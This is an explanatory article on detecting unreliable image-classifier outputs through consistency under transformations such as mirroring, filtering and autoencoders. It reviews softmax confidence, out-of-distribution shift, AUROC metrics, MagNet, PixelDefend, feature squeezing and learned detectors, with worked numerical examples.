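# Testing whether a classifier can be trusted on an input by transforming the input, and why the test fails out of distribution

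## The region where a classifier can be trusted

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on many labelled pictures. They return a label for any picture, right or wrong, and once a classifier is in use there is usually nobody to check its answers. Researchers have therefore built tests that flag doubtful ones. One family of tests makes a small change to the picture, such as adding noise, mirroring it or smoothing it, then runs the classifier again and treats a large change in the output as a warning. Whether this works depends on where the doubtful pictures lie relative to the ones the classifier handles well, which varies between pictures.

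### From a picture to a label

Take a classifier with three possible answers: cat, dog and truck. For each picture the network computes three raw scores, the logits. Suppose they come out as 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

softmax value of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

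Here that gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts cat, the class with the largest value, and that value, 0.844, is the softmax confidence.

Because the exponential grows so fast, modest changes in the logits produce large changes in confidence. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 6, for example, would raise the confidence to 0.976. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so scores of −6, −8 and −9 yield the same three probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. Since the classifier has no output for "none of these", a picture that scores badly on every class can get the same confidence as a clear photograph of a cat.

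*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured how misleading softmax confidence can be. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.80. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.91 on random noise. Softmax confidence is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. But wrong answers did tend to have lower confidence than right ones, so it can still rank pictures from more to less doubtful, and it has been the baseline for other methods ever since.

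### The generalisation region

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) defines which inputs a classifier can be trusted on. The problem space contains every image that someone could meaningfully assign to one of the classes, and a training set is a finite sample from it. The generalisation region (the paper's "generalization area") is the part of the problem space in which the trained network "decides reasonably correct", on both new and training images. The generalisation envelope is the boundary of this region. The region is specific to each trained network, so retraining can move it without changing the problem space.

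The word "reasonably" leaves the region's boundary vague. Experiments generally use a cruder rule that counts an input as inside the region if the classifier predicts its true class. This includes lucky guesses, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to measure whether an input is inside.

The rule needs the true label, which is not available when the classifier is in use, so a detector has to replace the rule. In the survey's notation, the detector computes a score D(x) for the input x and accepts the input as inside the region if D(x) is below a threshold T fixed in advance. Otherwise it rejects the input. The score can depend on the input, the output or anything the network computes in between. One minus the softmax confidence is about the simplest choice. The cat picture above would score 0.156, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would accept it.

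The generalisation region leaves out some images from the training distribution, meaning the source of the training images, and includes some images from elsewhere. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained a DenseNet, a common network design, that got 4.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same design got 22.37% wrong. Each test set holds 10,000 images, so 481 CIFAR-10 images and 2,237 CIFAR-100 images lay outside the region even though they came from the same source as the training data.

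Conversely, an image can look unlike anything in the training set and still lie inside the region. In *GIT*, which presents a detector of the same name, Lust and Condurache (2023) added enough noise to test images that the classifier got only half of them right. They counted the correctly classified half as good inputs, which a detector should accept. They object that earlier evaluations either dropped such images or counted them as errors. The objection seems right, because a method that only detects noise would score well under those evaluations but would be a poor guide to whether the classifier's answer is correct.

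### Three kinds of input outside it

The survey sorts the inputs outside the region into three kinds and places each on a map of feature space, the internal representation in which the network separates its classes. The map's main reference point is the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Much of the reasoning about detectors relies on this map, although it is a two-dimensional sketch and not a measurement.

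Ordinary errors are misclassified inputs that come from the same source as the training data and have not been tampered with. The survey places them close to the decision boundary. Either training put the boundary slightly in the wrong place, or noise in the image moved the input slightly across it. The two largest logits are almost equal near the boundary, so softmax confidence detects these errors fairly well.

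An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the standard form, the attacker looks for the image closest to the original that receives a different label. The survey gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see. According to Lust and Condurache, adversarial examples can occur almost anywhere outside the region where the classifier can be trusted, including in low-probability pockets. Such a pocket is a small patch deep inside the area the classifier assigns to one class that should belong to another, where training images were too sparse to correct the error. An input there is neither near the boundary nor far from normal images, so checking for low confidence or unusual distance won't detect it.

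In the 2023 paper by the same two researchers, the adversarial examples instead lie close to the boundary, because the experiment sets the strength of each attack so that it succeeds on only half of the images. The examples' position evidently depends on the strength of the attack, so results for weak attacks may not hold for strong ones.

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data. The survey's account, which places them outside the problem space or in the far tail of the training distribution, typically far from any decision boundary, is too simple because a network can give them features similar to those of a known class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features largely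 overlapped with those of the cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish the two. A detector based on distance from the known classes did barely better than chance.

### Novel classes and unfamiliar forms

"Out-of-distribution" covers two very different situations, known in the literature as semantic shift and covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes them by labels. Under semantic shift, the new inputs share no class with the training data, so their correct labels are not among the classifier's possible answers. Under covariate shift, the inputs belong to known classes but appear in an unfamiliar form, and the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same.

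Li and colleagues tested a novel class by training a small network to separate automobiles from trucks and then showing it dogs. The network labelled the dogs as trucks, with confidence values that overlapped entirely with those of real trucks. Lust and Condurache describe an unfamiliar form of known classes, in which a network trained on handwritten digits receives photographs of the same digits on house numbers.

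Because of this difference, an input can lie outside the generalisation region in two ways. The dog lies outside because both available answers are wrong, and more training on automobiles and trucks would not change that. The photographed 7 has a correct answer on the list, so it lies inside the region if the classifier gives that answer. If the classifier gives a wrong answer, the image lies outside, but we can at least imagine a cleaned-up version that the classifier would get right. Tests that rely on moving an input back into the region can work only if such a version exists.

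The split is sometimes unclear. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat is a novel class according to the labels, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is another animal in a new form. They also found that an earlier benchmark treated "basin" as a novel class for a classifier whose classes include "lakeside", though many pictures of the two are indistinguishable.

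Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with known classes in unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues think that many applications would benefit more from a classifier that handles mild changes than from a detector that flags them. In line with that view, the "full-spectrum" benchmark, one of several used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), counts such images as in-distribution. For severe changes, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that the prediction should be discarded if the distortion has destroyed the information that the answer depends on.

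Defining the target by the generalisation region partly settles this, because the detector should then reject an unfamiliar image exactly when the classifier gets it wrong. Yang and colleagues call this aim failure detection, as opposed to new-class detection. It is a demanding standard, and in one of their examples, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged, but the image fell by almost 40% in the rankings of two recent detectors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) also reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers become much harder to separate from its right ones once the images of known classes change form.

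### How researchers score a detector

A detector can make two mistakes, rejecting a good input or accepting a bad one, and moving the threshold makes one less common and the other more common. The usual summary of its performance, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random good one. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two good ones score 0.4 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order (only 0.3 against 0.4 is not), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 for softmax confidence on ordinary errors.

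A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many bad inputs. A stricter measure is the share of bad inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of good inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. This is usually called the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means an input that the detector accepts as good. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it in this form. Some papers instead report the complement, which is the share of bad inputs that the detector catches.

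Liang and colleagues tested softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 classifier with out-of-distribution photographs. The AUROC was high, at 0.953, but 34.7% of those photographs still got through at the 95% setting. Li and colleagues found worse results for classifiers with a thousand classes, where an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images got through across 14 networks and three image sources.

Neither measure depends on how common bad inputs are, though their frequency matters a great deal in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are bad, a detector that accepts 34.7% of the bad inputs and rejects 5% of the good ones would correctly reject about 65 inputs and wrongly reject 495, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

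### The datasets

Six collections of images recur in the experiments.

- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number and size of images, spread over 100 narrower classes such as otter, wardrobe and streetcar.
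- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) has more than 600,000 digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, cropped from street-level photographs.
- **STL-10**, from Stanford University, takes CIFAR-10 as its model but has larger images, 96 by 96 pixels.
- **LSUN** (Large-scale Scene Understanding) has photographs of ten kinds of scene, which experimenters crop or shrink to fit a CIFAR classifier.
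- **ImageNet** in its standard version has photographs in 1,000 classes; TinyImageNet is a subset with 200.

Experiments usually train a classifier on one dataset and use another as the out-of-distribution data. The kind of out-of-distribution input depends on the pair. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, house-number digits are a novel class. Nearly all of STL-10 consists of known classes in a somewhat different form, since nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. The tenth is monkey, where CIFAR-10 has frog, so only the monkey images have no correct answer.

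## What the transformation is supposed to do

A consistency test compares the classifier's responses to an image and to a transformed copy. The transformation has to preserve the correct label, since otherwise a changed answer would not be evidence of an error. Mirroring and smoothing both usually preserve it, but they have different purposes. Mirroring gives another, equally good view of the scene, and can be called a symmetry move. Smoothing is a cleaning move, meant to improve the picture by removing whatever caused the wrong answer.

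The literature often fails to distinguish transformations that could repair an input from those that could not. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) sort transformations by whether they change pixel values or pixel positions. This would group a contrast change with a smoothing filter, although only the filter could repair the input.

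### Symmetry moves

A photograph of a cat taken from slightly further left still shows a cat. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, call a change "natural" if realistic imaging conditions could produce it and it does not affect the content. They use mirroring, conversion to grey, a contrast increase by a factor of 1.3, a gamma correction (raising each pixel value to the power 0.85, which brightens the mid-tones) and a horizontal blur of 3 pixels. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, add a zoom of 3% or 5%, which imitates a camera moving closer, and a shift of half a pixel. They concede that they have no principled definition of "natural" changes and identify them by intuition.

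Whether a change is harmless depends on the classes. Mirroring suits CIFAR-10, where a mirrored ship is still a ship, but not the house numbers of SVHN, where a mirrored 2 is not a proper 2. The classifier must also have learned that the change is harmless. Liu and colleagues measured how far transforming undisturbed ImageNet photographs moved the class probabilities, on a scale where zero means no change. Mirroring moved them by 0.056 on average, while turning the picture upside down moved them by 1.352. People have no trouble recognizing upside-down ships, but training sets contain very few of them.

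The test can still be useful when a classifier has been trained on mirrored copies, as most are. Bahat and colleagues point out that such training rewards the right answer on a picture and on its mirror image separately, and does not force the two outputs to match. They compared a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with mirrored copies to one trained without them and found no meaningful difference in how well the test rejected errors.

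Classifiers can also be too unstable for the test. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) searched for the smallest geometric change that would alter a classifier's answer. On natural images, slight combinations of shift, rotation and zoom were enough to change the answers of standard convolutional networks. Those networks are more than ten years old, and the same experiments showed that training on transformed copies of images can greatly improve stability. The result is still a reason to check that a transformation doesn't change the answers on correctly classified images before relying on it, especially when combining several transformations.

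### Cleaning moves

A transformation meant to clean an image is based on a guess about what went wrong with it. Each of the three classical filters in Lust and Condurache's GIT detector targets a different disturbance.

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A pixel at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the filter. With σ = 0.5, a pixel contributes about 62% of its own new value, each direct neighbour 8% and each diagonal neighbour 1%. Averaging reduces noise that adds a small independent error to every pixel, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. It also removes fine texture, which Lust and Condurache consider a benefit because networks often learn accidental associations from such detail.

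The Wiener filter requires more information, namely the noise level and how the camera blurs a scene. It uses these to compute the image with the smallest expected squared difference from the undisturbed one. Roughly, it keeps the image components that are much stronger than the noise and suppresses those that the noise dominates. It is meant to correct sensor noise and blur from poor optics.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. One extreme value can shift an average but hardly changes the median, so the filter is suitable for removing salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white dots that corrupt pixels produce.

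GIT's fourth transformation is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The version for small images compresses 3,072 colour values into 768 numbers and rebuilds the picture from those. It learns only from the classifier's training images, so it should reproduce the features those images share and lose much of the rest. The filters target particular disturbances, while Lust and Condurache use the autoencoder for whatever else the classifier has not learned to ignore.

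The same operation can serve either purpose. For example, the 3-pixel blur on Bahat and Shakhnarovich's list imitates the effect of camera motion and also averages away noise.

Random noise belongs to neither group. Meng (2017, *MagNet*) considered using noise to clean images but rejected it because it changes good and bad inputs alike, without regard to what normal images look like. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017, *PixelDefend*) found that noise makes images less typical of the training data, which is the opposite of cleaning. Noise can still undo an adversarial change, but for other reasons.

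### Two conditions for a perfect test

Moving an input from outside the generalisation region to inside it by a transformation is called restoration. The argument for tests based on restoration comes down to two conditions:

(A) If the input is inside the region, the classifier gives the transformed copy the same answer.

(B) If the input is outside the region, the transformation keeps the true label and lands inside the region.

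Suppose a detector rejects an input exactly when the answer changes. Every good input keeps its answer by (A), so the detector accepts it. A bad input has a wrong answer by definition, but its copy has a right one, because by (B) the copy lies inside the region and has the same true label. The answer therefore changes, and the detector rejects the input. If both conditions always held, the detector would make no mistakes, and using it would not require knowing the true label.

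If (A) fails, the detector rejects a good input. If (B) fails, the detector usually misses an error. The copy may stay outside the region and receive the same wrong answer, or the transformation may destroy what made the picture a cat and leave something that really does look like a dog, which was the classifier's original answer. But the copy can also receive a different wrong answer, and the detector then still rejects the input. Condition (B) is therefore stronger than detection requires.

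Symmetry transformations are a natural choice for (A), since a good classifier should give the same answer for an equally valid view. Bahat and colleagues rely on the observation that wrong answers tend to change more than right ones under such transformations. Mirroring has no inherent tendency to bring a misclassified picture closer to the region, and they don't claim it does. Cleaning transformations are meant to achieve (B), but they may also remove something needed for classification.

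A small example shows both effects. Take a patch of almost uniform grey, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, in which a faulty sensor has turned one pixel white:

```
100  102  101
 99  255  100
101  100   98
```

In order, the nine values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 255. The middle one is 100, so a median filter with a 3-by-3 window sets the centre to 100. The window around each neighbouring pixel also contains only this one white value, so the neighbours stay grey. If the speck caused the wrong answer, the filter has restored the image, as (B) requires. A Gaussian filter with σ = 0.5 would do much worse, leaving the centre at 196 and spreading part of the speck over the surrounding pixels.

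Suppose instead that the sensor works and the white pixel is the landing light of a distant airplane. The nine numbers are the same, so the median filter writes 100 again and the light disappears. A ship's mast one pixel wide would also disappear, because it fills only three of the window's nine pixels. If the classification depended on that detail, the classifier's answer changes and the detector rejects a good image, so (A) has failed. No rule applied to these nine numbers alone can tell a speck from a light. That requires information from the rest of the picture, or knowledge of what airplanes look like.

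Several papers state requirements close to (A) and (B). Liu and colleagues require that the prediction change significantly on an adversarial example and stay unaffected on a normal image. This describes the response but not why it should occur. Lust and Condurache give restoration as the reason, but they relax (B) by using several transformations and hoping that at least one restores the input.

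Relaxing (B) in this way makes (A) harder to satisfy. If a detector rejected an input whenever any transformation changed the answer, each added transformation could add false alarms. With four transformations that each change the answer on 5% of good inputs, the detector could wrongly reject up to 20% of good inputs. GIT instead learns how much weight to give each transformation.

The plausibility of (B) depends on the kind of input. An adversarial example contains a definite alteration that a transformation might remove. But if an ordinary error comes from a misplaced decision boundary, the image contains no alteration to remove. Lust and Condurache accordingly conclude in their survey that methods which shift images towards the training data are not well suited to ordinary errors. For a novel class, (B) is impossible because the true label is not among the classifier's answers.

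### Cleaning with a learned model: MagNet and PixelDefend

Two methods from 2017 were designed to clean inputs using information that a simple filter lacks. They were meant mainly to recover the right answer, but comparing the classifier's answers before and after cleaning makes either one a consistency test.

Meng pictures the normal images for a task as a thin surface within the space of all possible images, with adversarial examples lying off it. MagNet passes an image through an autoencoder and measures how much the output differs from the original. A large difference suggests that the image is far from the surface, and MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, MagNet gives the classifier the autoencoder's output instead of the original image. This "reformer" should leave the classification of normal images unchanged and bring adversarial examples close to normal images, requirements that closely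 match (A) and (B).

Meng tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer. The classifier alone got none of the attacked images right. With MagNet, 93.7% of them were either classified correctly or rejected. When the attack aimed for more confident wrong answers, it had to alter the images more, which made the reformer less effective and the rejection of distant images more effective. Accuracy dipped in between, where images were too far from the surface for the reformer but not yet far enough for rejection, though it stayed above 80%.

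In these tests the attacker did not know about MagNet's autoencoder. When Meng ran the attack on the classifier and the reformer together, every resulting image defeated both. Choosing at random among eight autoencoders brought accuracy back to about 80%, if the attacker could not predict the choice. Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) rejected the claim that the defence is secure. Whether (B) holds therefore depends on the attacker as well as the transformation, since an attacker who knows the transformation can look for inputs on which it fails.

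PixelDefend replaces the autoencoder with PixelCNN, a model that computes the probability of an image by multiplying the probabilities of its pixel values, each given the values before it. Song and colleagues trained it on undisturbed images and found that adversarial changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale, about 3%, systematically lowered an image's probability. To clean an image, they look for the most probable image in which no colour value differs from the input by more than a fixed limit. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image row by row and replaces each value with the most probable one within the limit. It cleaned about 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a graphics card of the time.

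Without cleaning, a CIFAR-10 classifier got 0% of images right under the strongest of the attacks with a limit of 8. PixelDefend raised this to 46%, and to 70% when the classifier had also trained on adversarial examples. The theory behind this improvement has a gap, because PixelDefend moves images towards the training distribution, not towards the generalisation region. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack can already be typical of the training images, so making it more typical won't necessarily correct the answer.

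Cleaning also lowers accuracy on undisturbed images. With PixelDefend, it fell from 92% to 85%. On a test set of 10,000 images, at least 700 would therefore go from a right answer to a wrong one, and a consistency test would reject them all. Even if the test also rejected all 800 original errors, 700 of its 1,500 rejections would be false alarms. MagNet as a whole lowered accuracy on undisturbed CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%, partly by rejecting some of them. The eight autoencoders, used without rejection, gave between 88.7% and 89.3%.

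### Choosing the strength

Nearly every transformation has an adjustable strength. If the transformation is too weak, it leaves the input where it was, and if it is too strong, it moves good inputs out of the region. Song and colleagues describe this trade-off for PixelDefend, which limits how much it can change an image. A small limit may not be enough to return the image to the right distribution, and a large one may change what the image shows. With no effective limit, every picture would turn into the same image, the most probable one.

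Song and colleagues set the limit at 16 for CIFAR-10, deliberately above the size of the attack they expected. At that setting, accuracy under the strongest attack was 71% when attacks had a limit of 2, 46% when they had a limit of 8, and 24% when they had a limit of 16. The right strength thus depends on the size of the disturbance, which nobody knows in advance. They also tried an adaptive version, which leaves images alone if they are already probable enough. With a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it raised accuracy on undisturbed images from 88% to 90%. But they chose the cut-off with the possible attacks in mind, so this version needs some knowledge of the attacker.

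Symmetry transformations involve the same choice. Liu and colleagues sheared ImageNet photographs, shifting each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height in the image. They compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps that each increase the classifier's error.

| Shear | Undisturbed images accepted | Carlini–Wagner examples caught | Basic iterative examples caught |
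|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 98% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 98% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 98% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 96% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 93% | 71% |

No single shear strength is best for both attacks. A slight shear is enough to change the classifier's output on the Carlini–Wagner examples, so a stronger one only adds false alarms. The iterative examples need a much stronger shear, and at that strength the test rejects more than a quarter of unattacked images. These figures are somewhat rough because each comes from 120 attacked or 360 unattacked test images, and because the detector's threshold was refitted for every setting.

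Researchers try a range of settings and keep the one that works best on labelled examples. For GIT, Lust and Condurache tried values of σ from 0.1 to 1.0 and median windows from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels. At σ = 0.1, the Gaussian filter gives neighbouring pixels practically zero weight, so it barely changes the image. A 10-by-10 window spans almost a third of the width of a CIFAR image, and the median removes most details that fill less than half of the window. Choosing between such settings requires examples of bad inputs as well as good ones, and the best setting for those examples may not suit another kind of disturbance.

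Some images may have no good setting. In a 2020 survey, Lust and Condurache judge that tests using simple noise reduction tend to fail for adversarial examples on more complex datasets, because the filters could not remove the adversarial change without also distorting important parts of the picture. They later left the autoencoder out of GIT for ImageNet because simple autoencoders do not work well on large datasets.

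Other measurements only partly support this judgement. Song and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and then applies a median filter. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on undisturbed images from 92% to 84%. It restored accuracy to 78% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but restored no accuracy against the basic iterative method with a limit of 8. On ImageNet, whose images are much more complex, Liu and colleagues found that a median filter detected 99% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 53% of iterative ones, while accepting 88% of undisturbed images. So the kind of attack seems to matter at least as much as the complexity of the images.

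One of their results also casts doubt on whether restoration is the whole explanation. A maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the brightest one in its window, cleans photographs poorly. Yet it caught 88% of the iterative examples, far more than the median filter did, and still accepted 79% of undisturbed images.

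## Comparing the classifier's answers before and after

Most versions of the consistency test compare the softmax values before and after the transformation. Checking only whether the predicted class changes would miss some large changes in the output, such as a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.51, which leaves the class the same.

### The divergence score

Bahat and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They run the classifier on the image to get softmax values p₁, p₂ and so on, then on the transformed copy to get q₁, q₂ and so on, and compute

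D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

with one term per class. D is zero if the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. If it exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the image.

Suppose the classifier's output for cat, dog and truck is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on a picture and (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) on its mirror image. The three terms of D are 0.051, −0.032 and −0.008, so D is about 0.011. If the output on the mirror image is (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) instead, the terms are 0.989, −0.168 and −0.018, and D is about 0.80. With a threshold of 0.1, the test would accept the picture in the first case and reject it in the second.

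The order of the two outputs affects the result, because the original probabilities serve as the weights. Swapping the outputs in the second example gives 1.08 instead of 0.80. This seems to make little difference in practice, since Bahat and Shakhnarovich tried several other measures, including a symmetric one, and got similar results.

The test has a more serious weakness on pictures where the classifier is close to guessing. If the output goes from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), the answer changes from cat to dog, but D is only 0.001. The test accepts the picture, although the classifier's softmax confidence of 0.36 would have been a clear warning.

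### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, had already compared outputs this way to detect adversarial examples, using cleaning transformations instead of symmetry transformations. Their "squeezers" reduce the number of colour levels, apply a median filter, or average similar patches of the image. Their score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of softmax values, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The two examples above would score 0.10 and 1.20.

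Because the attack isn't known in advance, Xu and colleagues run several squeezers and keep the largest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of unattacked images exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples. They did use adversarial examples to choose the squeezers, trying several combinations and keeping the one that worked best across the attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the best combination caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples from eleven attacks and rejected 4.9% of unattacked images, with an AUROC of 0.957. On ImageNet it caught 85.9%, but the false alarm rate on new images was 8.3%, well above the intended 5%.

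A squeezer that is too strong makes the score useless. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to two levels per colour, the classifier's output changed so much on unattacked images that the threshold had to be 1.9997 out of a maximum of 2. The detector then caught 1.3% of adversarial examples.

Even the best combination detected only 21% of CIFAR-10 examples from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, and 55% of those from the basic iterative method. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older attacks are harder to detect because they change the image more, and the squeezers are suited to removing small changes.

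### Good on attacks, barely better on ordinary errors

On ImageNet, Bahat and colleagues used the divergence score to detect untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which succeed if the classifier picks any wrong class. The AUROC was 0.966 when the transformed copy was a mirror image, 0.964 for a 5% zoom and 0.941 for a gamma correction. None of these transformations is designed to remove an adversarial change, so detecting such a change doesn't seem to require a specialised filter. Taking the average or largest score across several transformations brought no clear improvement.

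The divergence score's advantage over softmax confidence grew when the attack was designed to produce more confident wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence then performed at or below chance, while the divergence score still worked well. This makes sense because such an attack directly raises softmax confidence.

Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, tracked only the classifier's confidence in its original answer while rotating the image in half-degree steps. For one attacked image, the first step reduced the confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to 13%. With 60 steps, their test distinguished attacked from unattacked images with up to 96.9% accuracy, but they tried it on only 15 classes, mostly maritime, and one simple attack.

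Attackers who know which test is in use can often satisfy it, so these figures apply only to attackers who don't.

The results for ordinary errors are much weaker. On ImageNet, the divergence score had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.842 for softmax confidence. This means it orders about one more pair of images in a hundred correctly, but it requires running the classifier twice.

Even this small advantage disappeared for some classifiers. Bahat and colleagues tested two versions of a CIFAR-100 classifier, one with standard training and one also trained on adversarial examples. The divergence score performed about the same as softmax confidence on the standard version (0.835 against 0.834) but worse on the adversarially trained version (0.825 against 0.842). On STL-10, it performed slightly better than softmax confidence on the standard version and slightly worse on the other.

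### A learned detector over several transformations

A single score per transformation ignores much of the information in the outputs, so Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a small neural network (the detector) to predict the classifier's errors from its logits. They run the classifier on the original image and on five copies: one mirrored, one blurred, one in grey, one with higher contrast, and one with a gamma correction. They sort the original's logits from highest to lowest and put each copy's logits in the same class order. They keep only the first few logits for each image (20 for ImageNet), so the detector receives 6 × 20 = 120 numbers.

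For example, if the logits for cat, dog and truck are (4, 2, 1) on the original and (2.5, 3, 1) on the mirrored copy, the detector receives these two rows. For a ship image that the classifier might confuse with an airplane, the first column would hold the ship logits and the second the airplane logits. The detector can therefore learn one pattern, in which the second logit becomes larger than the first after the transformation, instead of a separate pattern for each pair of classes.

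The detector trains on images that the classifier did not train on, since the classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. Training the detector also requires labels that show which of those images the classifier got wrong, while softmax confidence requires no such labels.

On ImageNet the learned detector reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.842 for softmax confidence. But Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained a version that saw only the logits of the original image, and most of the gain remained:

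| Classifier trained on | Softmax confidence | Learned detector, original only | Learned detector, original and five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

On ImageNet, 0.024 of the improvement came from using the logits better and 0.009 from the transformations. On STL-10, 0.008 came from the logits and 0.032 from the transformations. This may be because an ImageNet classifier has a thousand logits, so a single output already contains more information about what the picture might be. This is only a guess, because there are just three datasets and the classifiers are quite different.

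The STL-10 results also show that a transformation can be a poor test by itself and still improve the learned detector. The divergence score for the grey copy had an AUROC of 0.708, far below that of softmax confidence, but adding the grey copy to the detector's input raised the detector's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.822.

In a later revision of this work, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) dropped both the divergence score and the learned detector. They average the softmax values over the original image and its transformed copies, and use the average for the predicted class as the confidence. This requires no training. They treat the copies as other photographs of the same scene, so the average estimates how well the classifier does on that scene.

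### When consistency adds something to confidence

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked directly whether the extra runs are worth it. Their Decision Consistency Framework uses six mild transformations: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. It computes two quantities for each image:

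- **Label stability** is the share of copies that keep the original answer.
- **Confidence deviation** is the average absolute change in the largest softmax value.

The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. If five of six copies keep the answer and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or 0.87. A high score suggests that the answer is right.

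Kalita and Singh first prove a limit on when an answer can change. Call the gap between the two largest logits the margin, and the list of changes in the logits from the original to the copy the displacement, Δ. Suppose the answer changes from class a to class b. On the original, a was ahead of b by at least the margin, so b must have gained at least that much on a. Therefore

margin ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

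where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the displacement, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The second step holds because the difference between two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. For a picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, the margin is 2, so a change of answer requires a displacement of at least 1.41. Lowering cat by 1 and raising dog by 1 has exactly this length and produces a tie.

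Whether the answer changes thus depends on the margin and the displacement. The margin is known from the original output, so the copies can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh give a condition under which it adds none. If, among images with the same original logits, the displacement has the same distribution for correctly and incorrectly classified images, then knowing it doesn't help predict whether an answer is right. Label stability and confidence deviation are computed from the logits and the displacement, so they don't help either. The best possible detector then has the same AUROC with or without the copies.

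The proof compares the copies with the best possible use of the logits. Softmax confidence does not make the best use of them, as the learned detector on ImageNet shows, so a consistency score could beat softmax confidence even when it adds no information beyond the original logits.

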